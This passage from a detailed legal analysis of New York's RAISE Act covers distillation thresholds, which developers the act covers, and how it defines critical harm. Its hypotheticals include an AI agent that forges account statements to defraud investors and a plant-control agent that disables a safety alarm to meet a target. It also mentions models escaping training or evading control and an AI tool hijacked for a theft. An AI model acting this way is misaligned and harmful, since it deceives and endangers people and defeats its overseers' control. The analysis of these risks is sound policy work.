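One commenter on an article by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz confused the two versions and could not find the floor, because the Senate website's download link led to the March print. The commenter thought the floor mattered for a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialized models and whose intern then spent a couple of hundred dollars distilling a giant Meta model. But the March print would probably not have covered this fund either. The intern's model cost far less than $5 million, and the fund's spending on specialized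 models would have counted only if those were frontier models.

The floor most benefited companies already subject to the act. Under the March print, a large developer had to meet the full set of duties for every distilled model it deployed, including minor ones that cost a few thousand dollars. The June text removed that burden, but it also let a large developer release a $4 million distilled model nearly as capable as its flagship with no separate duties.

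The $5 million floor also reduced the testing that the teacher's safety plan had to cover. The March print required a developer to assess whether someone could use its model to create "another foundation model" in a dangerous way, but the June text changed the phrase to "another frontier model." A student that cost less than $5 million would rarely be a frontier model, so a developer could leave most cheap distillation out of this part of its testing.

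Labenz asked Bores what the bill would lose without the clause, given how cheap distillation is and how high the bill's cost thresholds were. Bores answered that it would lose all coverage of models like DeepSeek's, but this is true only of the costliest such models. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI's o3-pro model, whose estimate was that probably no distilled model in mid-2025 had both cost over $5 million and matched its teacher, though Claude Haiku might have been an exception. Its forecast was that about six companies outside the leading American labs would be making such models by 2029. A chatbot's guess is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the low cost of most distillation.

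### A lab's own small model

The clause was easiest to apply within a single company. A lab might spend $280 million training a flagship with 2 × 10^26 operations, then $12 million distilling it into a smaller model that costs a tenth as much to run. The lab would know both models' sizes, operation counts and costs, so it could dispute only whether their capabilities were similar. That would be hard to deny if it advertised the small model as nearly as good as the flagship.

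If the distilled model qualified as a frontier model, the lab could cover it and the original model in one protocol. The lab still had to record the tests it ran on the distilled model and put appropriate safeguards in place before deploying it, and could not assume that the original model's safeguards had survived distillation.

MultiState cites OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as examples of small distilled models. Public estimates put the training compute of their likely teacher models below 10^26 operations, so the distillation clause probably would not have covered either one.

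### A startup's $200,000 distillation

At $2 an hour, $200,000 buys 100,000 hours on an H100. At 40% of the chip's peak speed, that is enough to train a student model with 8 billion parameters on about 3 trillion tokens. The student would not be a frontier model, however powerful its teacher was, because $200,000 is one twenty-fifth of the $5 million floor.

Many startups would begin with a free model that another company had trained, perhaps for $30 million, and use the teacher's answers to improve it. The June text defines compute cost as the cost "incurred to pay for compute" in the final run. Such a startup did not incur the $30 million, so the better reading is that only its own $200,000 counts.

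Under the March print, this student model would have counted as a frontier model, but the startup would still have had no obligations because it had not spent enough to be a large developer.

Labenz had contributed to an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned an OpenAI model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, for about $25, and the model became hostile on subjects unrelated to code. Labenz mentioned it to show how much freedom the bill left to people on small budgets. The experiment did not involve distillation, but it also shows that a developer can make a model much more dangerous for far less than $5 million.

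### A rival's unauthorized distillation

In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models without permission. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of fragments of text since at least late 2024, partly through intermediaries that hid who was sending the requests. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique, but objected to the scale and methods of these campaigns and to the breach of American companies' terms of use.

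China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral and common practice, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and accused the United States of double standards. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for an earlier accusation against Moonshot, and that some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations.

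There is reasonably good evidence that the practice is widespread. According to Toner, Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that it judged to be attempts at distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The agencies' details are less reliable. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or they may have got the dates wrong.

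New York had replaced the June text before the agencies published their advisory, so any application of its distillation clause is hypothetical. The definition did not mention permission to distill, so a rival that distilled a model through fake accounts would have been in the same position as one that paid for a license. Being abroad would not have exempted a rival whose model was available in New York.

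Proving that the clause applied would have been the hard part. The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. By public estimates, GPT-4o was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which would rule out K2. Fable may exceed that figure, but the Attorney General would have needed Anthropic's records to prove it and to show that K3 was smaller than Fable. Anthropic might have wanted to help the state regulate a rival, but not if that meant revealing how it trains its models.

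Moonshot could also have argued that distillation contributed too little to its model's training to have "produced" it. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. The bill does not specify how much of a student's training must come from its teacher. A court might not have found the percentage decisive, because a small amount of well-chosen data can make a large difference late in training and the agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

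The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the data that DeepSeek acquired through distillation. The June text's definition of compute cost would also have left out the cost of that data.

A developer might also have had to report a rival's distillation of its model. The bill required developers to report unauthorized use of their models if that use was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Copying a model's writing style would not meet that condition, but extracting detailed knowledge of pathogens might.

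### Distillation under the amended act

The amended act has no distillation clause, so under the New York State Assembly's text, a distilled model counts as a frontier model only if it meets the operations threshold on its own. The $12 million model distilled from the $280 million flagship would take fewer than 10^25 operations to train on the same chips, so the amended act would not treat it as a frontier model.

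One possible exception is a student made by deleting some of the teacher's weights and retraining the rest to imitate the original. The amended act adds the operations used for any "material modifications" to those used for the earlier model, so all of the teacher's operations might count toward such a student's total. A rival that trains a student only on the teacher's answers does not modify the teacher, so that student's count starts from zero.

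## Which companies had to comply?

The June text put duties only on *large developers*, defined as persons that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total compute costs training such models. Bores, discussing an earlier version of the bill on The Cognitive Revolution, thought the number of such companies was still in single digits or had perhaps just reached double digits. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) named OpenAI and Meta among the bill's targets.

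The two parts of the test overlap almost completely. A non-distilled frontier model had, by definition, a compute cost above $100 million, so a company that trained even one had also passed the spending total. The bill measures this spending in "compute costs", which it defines by published prices. A lab that paid only $70 million for computing with a list price of $110 million would therefore probably have passed the total too, even though the bill refers to what a company "has spent".

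The total therefore mattered to companies whose only frontier models were distilled ones, each costing more than $5 million. A company with twenty such models at $5.1 million each would have a total of $102 million and qualify as a large developer, but with nineteen its total would be $96.9 million and it would not qualify. Bores's example was twenty distillations at $5 million each, but that company would fall just short under the June text, which required each model to cost more than $5 million and the total to exceed $100 million. A company that spent $120 million on thirty distilled models at $4 million each would not be covered either, because none would be a frontier model, so its total would be zero.

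It is hard to name a company that this route would have covered. An o3-pro forecast published by Zvi Mowshowitz listed Cohere, Databricks and Perplexity as possible makers of distilled models above the $5 million floor by 2029, but a company could make one such model and still spend far less than the $100 million required for coverage.

The total had no time limit, so a company could not lose its status by waiting. It also could not easily avoid that status by dividing its distillation between subsidiaries, because the bill defined "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert".

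### Universities, governments and buyers

The bill did not count accredited colleges and universities as large developers "to the extent" that they were engaging in academic research. The exemption covered only that research, so a university that sold access to a frontier model could not have relied on it for that business. An independent research institute that was not an accredited college could not have relied on it at all.

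Bores explained the exemption for universities by saying that companies under pressure from competitors and quarterly profits may skip a safety test, and that he did not see the same pressure in academic research. Universities may therefore take fewer shortcuts, but their models would be no harder to steal or misuse. In the R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a letter of May 12, eight organizations and the policy analyst Neil Chilson asked why the bill would exempt Empire AI, a computing project for New York's universities, if models were inherently dangerous. The June text does not name Empire AI, though it would have exempted the universities' own academic research. Few universities could pay for a $100 million training run, so the exemption mattered little in practice.

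The act did not cover government bodies, because only a "person" could be a large developer and the bill defined a person as an individual, a company or another "nongovernmental" organization. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes this as a carve-out for state agencies, but the wording applies equally to federal ones. A contractor that trained a model for an agency would still have counted as a person.

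The buyer of a frontier model also became the large developer if the seller transferred full intellectual property rights, including the right to resell the model, and kept none. This applied even if the buyer had not trained any model or spent $100 million. A company that bought a failed lab's flagship model for $3 million would have taken on the developer's duties. The rule also stopped a private university from training a model under the research exemption and then selling it to a company that would have no duties under the bill.

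The developer's duties passed to a buyer only if the transfer was complete. If the seller kept even a right to use the model internally, it remained the large developer, even if the buyer controlled how the public used the model. An ordinary license did not shift the duties either. The clause also left a gap where the seller was a government body, because it referred to a transfer by a "person". A company that bought a model from a federal laboratory, or perhaps from a public university, could have argued that the clause did not apply.

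### Companies building on another developer's model

A bank that used a frontier model to answer customers' questions had no duties under the bill because it had not trained the model, even though the bill's definition of "deploy" includes use. For the same reason, the bill put no duties on a startup that sold an app built on the model or a data center that rented out the chips. Encode, an advocacy group that supported the bill, said the same of cloud providers and smaller developers that modify existing models.

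The ban on dangerous deployments is a possible exception. The duty to write a safety plan fell on "the large developer of such frontier model", but the ban applied to "a large developer" and "a frontier model", without requiring that the developer had trained that model. A cloud company that had trained its own frontier model and also offered a rival's to customers might therefore have been subject to the ban for both.

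Companies that fine-tuned an existing model would almost never have had to comply. Suppose a company took a free model that had cost $150 million to train and spent $20 million improving it. Even if the original's computing operations and cost counted toward the improved version, and a court held that the company had "trained" a frontier model, the company would have spent only $20 million of its own money. The $100 million threshold for total spending could therefore have exempted a company that did no distillation.

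A first-time developer had no duties until it had trained its first frontier model, so it did not have to report a theft of the weights during that training run. It did need a safety plan before deploying the model. The text does not specify whether a company "has trained" a model when the run ends or as soon as the model passes both thresholds, which could be weeks earlier.

### Developers outside New York

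Section 1424 limited the act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". The location of a company's headquarters did not matter. A California lab was covered if New Yorkers could use its chatbot. So was a lab that trained its model in Texas with help from three engineers in Manhattan, or one that ran its model on a server in Buffalo.

Bores described the clause slightly more broadly than its words allow, saying that any employees or business presence in New York would be enough. But a sales office that had nothing to do with the model would not make the model "developed, deployed, or operating" there. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary described the clause too narrowly, as covering only developers that make their models available to New York residents. That leaves out models that a company develops or uses in the state without releasing them.

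The R Street letter objected that the bill would regulate developers regardless of their location or "direct business ties to New York". The objection was right about location, but a developer with no connection to the state could stay outside the act by keeping its model out of New York. The letter's better argument was that New York would become a de facto national regulator. A lab normally offers the same model across the country, so it would have to test and protect that model to New York's standard everywhere.

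The act applied to foreign labs that made frontier models foreseeably available to New Yorkers, such as a Chinese company that published one for anyone to download. Collecting a fine would have been much harder if the company had no offices or assets in the United States.

### Would the act have burdened startups?

The R Street letter argued that safety reviews before deployment would be a barrier to entry, "disproportionately affecting upstart model developers". Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that signed the letter, later called the bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups", as quoted by Mowshowitz. The American Innovators Network, a startup lobby, warned in *PROTECT NEW YORK’S TECH ECONOMY* that the act would crush small firms with compliance burdens.

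As a description of the act's direct duties, this is wrong for almost every startup. The letter's own figures help show why. It counted more than 2,000 AI startups in New York, not 9,000, including 35 "unicorns" (private companies worth at least $1 billion). It said they had collectively raised $17 billion, though the sentence could mean all 2,000 or only the 35. If it means all of them, the average startup had raised at most $8.5 million, less than a tenth of the cost of one qualifying training run. If it means the unicorns, the average is about $490 million, and a company would have to spend a fifth of that on a single final run to qualify.

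Some of the letter's other objections also no longer applied by the time of the vote. It objected to the annual independent audits, which the legislature removed. It warned that the bill might require official approval before a release, but the June text has no such requirement. Encode replied that small startups were completely exempt and would benefit from greater confidence in the models they built on. Bores said he chose the $100 million figure because critics of earlier bills had objected that those bills would cover startups. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that some startups and investors supported the bill.

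Encode overstated when it said that the act applied only to "very large companies". Coverage under the June text depended on spending on computing, not on revenue or staff. A company with forty employees, no product and $1 billion from investors would have been a large developer after training one frontier model. Such a company is a startup in the ordinary sense, and the act would have burdened it, though it could presumably afford to hire someone to write a safety plan.

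Two days before the vote, the AI Alliance (2025), an association whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, made a more serious argument. It pointed out in a letter that many startups build on open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and adapt. Those developers cannot control what others do with a published model. If the act required them to anticipate misuse, they might stop publishing their best models or forbid New York companies to use them. Startups would then have to pay for models they had been getting free, or use older ones. CCIA, a trade association that asked Hochul to veto the bill, also warned of damage to publicly shared models.

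Exempting startups does not answer this argument, because the harm reaches them through their suppliers. Encode replied that nothing in the bill was incompatible with open models. The cybersecurity requirements covered only models within the developer's control, and the bill had no provision on responsibility for "derivative" models. This is true but incomplete, because the safety plan had to include tests of whether someone could modify the model dangerously. On the podcast, Labenz similarly told Bores that a rule treating open and closed models alike still makes open release harder. Bores answered that developers should weigh the risk of each kind of release. He did not expect the bill to change their behavior, given how severe the harms had to be, and he said the legislature could amend the law if open development began to shut down.

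The threshold limited how much startups stood to lose. The act did not cover DeepSeek-V3, and by public estimates it covered hardly any open model that startups were using in mid-2025. Startups could have kept using those models and any successors below 10^26 operations. They would have lost more only if the best open models passed the threshold and their developers judged them too risky to publish. Startups would then have lost access to models whose release the bill was meant to prevent. The AI Alliance's argument is strongest for safe models that developers would withhold because they feared a vague standard.

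### Would developers have withdrawn their models?

Under section 1424, a lab that closed its Manhattan office would still have had to comply as long as New Yorkers could use its model. Opponents predicted both that developers would leave New York and that they would stop offering their models there, but leaving would have achieved little if the models remained available in the state.

Withdrawing the model from New York is a more sensible way to avoid the act, and the R Street letter and the AI Alliance both predicted it. Meta had set a partial precedent with Llama 4, a family of open models released in April 2025, whose license withheld the models from companies based in the European Union. But a license that excluded New York companies might not have taken an open model outside the act. The June text covers a model that its developer makes "foreseeably available" to others, and a developer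 can foresee that some New Yorkers will download a file that is free to everyone else. The developer of a closed model could have blocked New York users more effectively, but it would also have had to cut off businesses that serve New Yorkers through the model and stop its own staff from using it in the state.

Bores argued that the bill asked for too little to make this worthwhile. He told Andrews, in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, that companies had made safety commitments to the Biden administration and at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and that the bill held them "to even less than what they promised". In August 2025, he and Gounardes added that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had voluntarily agreed to follow the European Union's code of practice for AI. In the announcement, *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, Gounardes (2025) presented this as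 proof that the objections to the RAISE Act were absurd.

This is good evidence that most large developers could afford to write and publish a safety plan, but weaker evidence about the rest of the act. A company can abandon a voluntary promise without risking a $10 million fine. The European Union is also a much larger market than New York. Meta, the American company with the most to lose from limits on open models, had refused to sign the code.

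Encode argued that companies would stay for New York's large market and skilled workers, and that opponents had wrongly predicted an exodus over three earlier bills. One of those bills, the Health Information Privacy Act, is a poor example because Hochul vetoed it in December 2025. Still, withdrawal seems unlikely for the big closed labs, which already published safety plans and would have lost every customer in the state by leaving. It was more plausible for a developer that earned nothing from New Yorkers' downloads of its open model. The June text was in force for eight days at most, so nobody could observe how developers would have responded.

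### The $500 million revenue test

The amended act takes its coverage rules from SB 53, the California law that Hochul wanted to enact in place of the June text. These rules divide developers into two tiers.

A *frontier developer* is a person that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control. Revenue from any business counts, so a frontier developer with no sales is a large frontier developer if its parent is a retailer with revenue above $500 million in that year.

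Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must write and follow a full safety framework, and the Attorney General can seek fines under the act only from them. The table applies both versions to invented cases, assuming each model is available in New York.

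| Developer | June text | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| Lab with $5 billion in revenue and a $200 million frontier model | Large developer | Large frontier developer |
| Startup with $20 million in revenue and the same model | Large developer | Frontier developer |
| Lab with $5 billion in revenue whose only large model took 1.5 × 10^26 operations and cost $93 million | Not covered | Large frontier developer |
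| Startup with $20 million in revenue and that $93 million model | Not covered | Frontier developer |
| Company that trained twenty models on a frontier model's answers, at $5.1 million each | Large developer | Not covered |
| Company that bought all rights to a frontier model but trained none | Large developer | Not covered |
| Lab with $5 billion in revenue, early in its first frontier training run | Not covered | Large frontier developer |

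Morrison Foerster describes the change as narrowing the group with the heaviest duties. The change removed well-funded startups from that group, but the third and last rows show that it also added members. The American Innovators Network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* welcomed the amendments for recognizing the needs of "Little Tech". Yet a small company that trains a model cheaply now has duties it would not have had under the June text.

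The amended definition no longer covers buyers because it has no transfer clause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that companies that only use, host, license or build on others' models are not frontier developers. The geographic clause is unchanged. SB 53 has no equivalent geographic limit, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

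Gluck also describes the amended act as exempting universities, but the New York State Senate's text exempts only accredited colleges and universities "in New York State", along with Empire AI. A private university in Massachusetts that trained a frontier model for research and made it available in New York would apparently be a frontier developer, and a large one if its tuition, grants and other income exceeded $500 million.

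Revenue is a reasonable way to judge whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the company's models are. A company could raise billions of dollars, train the most capable model in the world and have no duty to write a safety framework until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. The June text would have required that company to have a safety plan before deploying its first frontier model.

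Under the amended act, the public will at least be able to see which companies are in the heavier tier. These large frontier developers must register with the new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will publish their names. Registration had opened by November 2026, ahead of a January 1 deadline, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

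## What counted as critical harm?

The June text defined a *critical* harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer brought about or materially enabled by using, storing or releasing a frontier model. The harm also had to come about through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Three more conditions applied if another person inflicted the harm.

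Most of the act's duties depended on the definition of critical harm. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) quotes the bill's aim as protecting consumers from "automated crime, bioweapons and other widespread harm and destruction". The definition covered automated crime and bioweapons but not much other widespread harm. For example, if a chatbot helped someone build a conventional bomb that killed 500 people, the deaths would not count as critical harm.

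### The size of the harm and the link to the developer

Deaths and serious injuries count together, so ten deaths and ninety serious injuries are enough. Casualties and financial damage are counted separately, so an attack that killed 90 people and did $900 million in damage would meet neither threshold. The bill does not define "serious injury", but a court might have borrowed from New York's Penal Law, where "serious physical injury" includes lasting damage to a person's health.

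Encode described the bill as covering harms of this size "in a single incident", but the New York State Senate's June text has no such limit. Losses from separate thefts could therefore be added together, so a model that stole $5,000 from each of 200,000 people would reach $1 billion. The phrase "damages to rights in money or property" is also broad and leaves open whether a fall in a company's share price counts.

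"Materially enabled" extends the definition to developers that contributed to a harm without inflicting it. "Storage" covers a model that thieves copied from a developer's servers before its release. The March print also listed the "creation" of a model. Deleting that word helped developers a little, because if a model broke out of its training environment and did damage, the Attorney General would have had to argue that training was a form of "use" or "storage".

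### How can a machine commit a crime?

The weapons route did not depend on who acted or whether the act was criminal. Under the other route, the model had to act "with no meaningful human intervention", and its conduct had to be a Penal Law crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. Soliciting or aiding such a crime also counted. Both requirements had to be met, although Zvi Mowshowitz lists autonomy and crime as alternatives.

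Most serious crimes combine an act with a state of mind. Larceny, for example, means taking property with intent to deprive the owner of it, so someone who takes another person's suitcase by mistake has not committed larceny. This requirement is hard to apply to an AI model because there is no agreed way to establish whether a model intends anything. The June text avoids the problem with the words "if committed by a human". A court would ask whether a person who did what the model did would be guilty.

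Juries can't observe intent directly, so they already infer it from conduct. If an employee forged a customer's signature, moved the customer's money to a hidden account and deleted the record, few juries would believe it was an accident. A court could infer a model's intent from its logs in the same way.

The text does not specify what the imagined person knows. Suppose an error in a model's training data leads it to tell investors, wrongly, that a company is profitable. A person who said the same thing and sincerely believed it would not be committing fraud. It is sensible to assume that the imagined person has the information the model had, because otherwise any expensive mistake could be treated as a crime.

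Recklessness and gross negligence are easier to apply. Under the Penal Law, a reckless person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it. The Penal Law doesn't define "gross negligence" as a mental state, but a court would probably equate it with criminal negligence, which means failing to notice such a risk when a reasonable person would have. A court can apply that standard by comparing the model's conduct with a reasonable person's, without a theory of what goes on inside the model.

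The clause classifies a harm for the purposes of the act, but doesn't convict anyone or give victims a right to compensation. A commenter on Mowshowitz's article thought it implied that AI companies should be liable when an independent system does something criminal. That overstates the clause's effect, but the commenter may be right about the motive, since prosecutors can charge a person who uses a model to steal but may have no one to charge when a model steals without anyone intending it.

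### When another person did the harm

The June text has a special rule for harm that "an intervening human actor" inflicts. Such harm does not count as the result of the developer's activities unless:

- those activities were a substantial factor in bringing it about;
- the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of them;
- alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

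All three conditions had to be met. The rule matters most for weapons, because a harm in which people played a large part would usually fail the autonomy requirement anyway.

The word "probable" is the hardest to interpret. If it means more likely than not, the rule excludes nearly all harm from weapons, since mass murder is never the likely result of releasing a chatbot. Courts tend to avoid readings that leave a provision with almost no effect. New York's courts also take a looser view of foreseeability in negligence cases. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), the state's highest court upheld a verdict against a contractor that had left a roadside worksite poorly protected, even though the driver who crashed into it had suffered a seizure after failing to take his epilepsy medicine. The contractor had to foresee only the general danger of a car entering the site, not the seizure.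 On a similar reading, a developer would have to foresee that some users would seek help with weapons, but not which user or which weapon.

Mowshowitz called the definition a robust way of saying "if you trigger this provision you screwed up". That is mostly true when a person does the harm, because the harm counts as critical only if the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution. It is less true when a model acts alone, because the three conditions do not apply and even a harm that nobody could have foreseen or prevented could be critical. Whether the developer had broken the law would still depend on its duties, including the ban on creating an "unreasonable" risk.

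### What changed three days before the vote

The wording was looser until the New York State Senate's final print, S6953-B, changed it on June 9. In the March print, a model only had to act with "limited" human intervention, and a developer was responsible for harm inflicted by another person if the developer's activities had made it "substantally easier or more likely" for that person to inflict it. The middle print, S6953-A, kept both phrases.

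Both changes narrowed the definition. Suppose an agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software) runs a fraud for a month, and a person reviews its work every Friday. Those reviews could count as "limited" intervention, but it would be hard to say there was no meaningful intervention. Clicking "approve" without reading anything might not change the result under either version.

The new rule on harm caused by other people helped developers more. Under the March print, the Attorney General had to show only that the model had given the attacker substantial help. Under the June text, a developer could admit that and still win by showing that the attack was unforeseeable or that no reasonable precaution would have made a difference. The definition of critical harm now depended partly on how careful the developer had been.

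### A novice who makes a pathogen

Suppose a man with no scientific training spends four months asking a frontier model how to produce a dangerous pathogen. The model finds the errors in his failed attempts. He releases the pathogen in a train station and seriously injures 130 people.

The size test is met, and the harm came through a biological weapon. Because a person inflicted it, the three conditions apply. The man's chat logs would be the main evidence on whether the model was a substantial factor. It probably was if it solved problems he had been stuck on, but probably not if it only repeated a textbook he already owned.

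The developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen this misuse, especially if it had published a warning about it or read a competitor's. Encode quotes an OpenAI safety review warning that the company's models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

The remaining question is whether the developer could reasonably have prevented the harm. If it had released the model without the filters its competitors used, the harm would very likely count. If it had strong filters and the man evaded them with a new trick, the developer could argue that it had done everything reasonable. The Attorney General might answer that monitoring should have caught four months of questions about a pathogen.

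### An agent that commits a billion-dollar fraud

Suppose an investment firm builds an agent on a frontier model and instructs it to raise as much money as possible. The agent invents past returns, forges account statements and sends them to 40,000 people, who lose $30,000 each. Nobody at the firm reads the messages.

The agent's fraud caused $1.2 billion in losses and is probably critical harm. A person who forged the statements to obtain the money would be guilty of larceny by false pretenses, which requires intent, and nobody meaningfully intervened in what the agent did. The developer did not run the agent, but it released the model that made the fraud possible, so the Attorney General could argue that the release materially enabled the loss.

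If a manager at the firm had ordered the forgeries and checked them each day, the same loss to investors would fall outside the definition, though prosecutors could charge the manager.

A case is harder to classify if a criminal tells the agent to defraud 40,000 people and then leaves it alone. The June text does not settle whether an instruction given at the start counts as meaningful human intervention. One could argue that the agent carried out the fraud without intervention, or that hardly any intervention is more meaningful than choosing the crime. If a court decided that the instruction did not count, the developer could still argue that the criminal was an intervening human actor and rely on the three conditions.

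### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Condon (2026) reported in *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* that the theft took minutes and that the FBI attributed it to TraderTraitor, the North Korean group behind a $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit the year before. Radcliffe reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that Binance was examining an engineer's compromised laptop. In November, Futurism reported that Binance's investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was Binance's own and was the only new element in the attack.

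New York had replaced the June text by October, so applying it here is hypothetical. This example also assumes that the tool ran on a frontier model and that the hackers could not have succeeded without it. The loss is more than six times the threshold. Binance promised to reimburse its customers, but that would only shift the loss to Binance.

The theft would still almost certainly not be critical harm. It involved no weapon of the listed kinds, and people planned and directed it for months. The Attorney General might argue that the model performed the tool's part of the theft alone. But the court would have to imagine a person in the tool's place, and the closest match may be an employee whom thieves tricked into opening a door. That employee did not intend to steal, and may not even have been reckless. Because the harm fits neither of the two routes, the court would not reach the three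 conditions on human actors.

The same reasoning would exclude most large cyberattacks that people direct. If a gang used a frontier model to write software that cut the power to hospitals, and 200 patients died, the attack would normally fall outside the definition because the gang controlled it. Encode mentioned malicious code alongside biological weapons among the risks the bill addressed, but code that a model writes for a human attacker would rarely qualify. The omission is surprising because SB 1047, the vetoed California bill that inspired the act, had a separate category for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including those for which a model provided precise instructions.

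### Did developers have to answer for other people's misuse?

In a June 3 letter, the technology trade association CCIA (2025) objected that the bill made developers liable for what third parties did with their models. CCIA argued that if a mechanic modifies an engine and it explodes, the mechanic is responsible, not the engine's maker.

The letter's objection was reasonable given the wording at the time. An engine maker could make an explosion "substantially easier" just by selling an engine, whether or not it could have predicted what the mechanic would do. The final print, six days later, resolved much of this objection. A modification that the maker could not have foreseen fails the second condition, and one that it could not reasonably have guarded against fails the third. If engine makers knew that mechanics often made a certain change, and a cheap part would have prevented the explosions,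 holding the maker responsible would be easier to justify.

Opponents kept making the argument after the change. In *NetChoice NY RAISE Act Veto Request*, Hedger (2025) wrote to Hochul for another trade association that the bill punished developers for "unforeseen, creative misuses by bad actors", and criticized it for making them predict "reasonably foreseeable" misuse. But in the June text, that phrase appears only in the rule that limits developers' responsibility. The separate duty to test for misuse covers only misuse that would increase the risk of critical harm.

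In January 2026 comments on the signed act, CCIA (2026) repeated the engine comparison, again without mentioning the three conditions. It also complained that developers could not use contracts to shift liability to their users. The March print voided such contracts, but the June text omits that clause.

The objection is stronger for open models. The AI Alliance warned that developers of these models would be liable for "scenarios they cannot prevent". Taken literally, the third condition excludes those scenarios. But a developer can always prevent misuse of an open model by not publishing it, and the June text does not make clear whether keeping the weights private counts as either an "alternative design" or a "security measure". If it does, the third condition protects open developers much less than closed ones. A court could read "reasonably" as not requiring a developer to withhold a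 useful model, but a developer could not have been sure of that before release.

Encode also argued for placing some responsibility on developers because, by the time prosecutors can charge someone for using a biological weapon, the victims may already be dead. This argument is persuasive for weapons, but it applies equally to a human-directed attack on a power grid, which the definition of critical harm leaves out.

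### Catastrophic risk in the amended act

The amended act replaces the term *critical harm* with *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities will materially contribute to a disaster. The table compares the New York State Assembly's text of the amendment with the earlier versions.

| Element | March print | June text | Amended act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | 100 or more | More than 50 |
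| Financial damage | At least $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion, not counting lost equity value |
| Must come from a single incident | No | No | Yes |
| Developer's activities | Creation, use, storage or release | Use, storage or release | Development, storage, use or deployment |
| Role of a listed weapon | Its creation or use | Its creation or use | Expert-level help in creating or releasing it |
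| Human role in a model's crime | Limited intervention | No meaningful intervention | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Crimes that count | Penal Law crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Same | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, plus cyberattacks |
| Model evading control | Not a separate route | Not a separate route | A separate route |
| Harm by another person | Developer made it substantially easier or more likely | Three conditions | No special rule |

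The amended definition is broader in some places and narrower in others. An outbreak that injured 60 people now meets the casualty threshold. But the act excludes risks from information publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A model that repeated a textbook to the man in the pathogen example would therefore not create a catastrophic risk. The fraudulent agent's conduct is still covered as theft, though its developer could argue that 40,000 separate deceptions were not a single incident.

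The new, shorter list of crimes also omits manslaughter, which the June text covered. Suppose an AI agent running a chemical plant disables an alarm to meet a production target, and 120 workers die. A person who consciously took that risk could be guilty of manslaughter, but under the new list the Attorney General would have to argue that the conduct was also assault or that the model had evaded its user's control.

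The amended act adds cyberattacks but still does not cover the Binance theft, because it counts them only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. The Attorney General could argue instead that a hijacked tool is a model "evading the control" of its user, though that phrase more naturally describes a model that escapes by its own actions than one that thieves have taken over.

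## What did the ban on deploying a dangerous model forbid?

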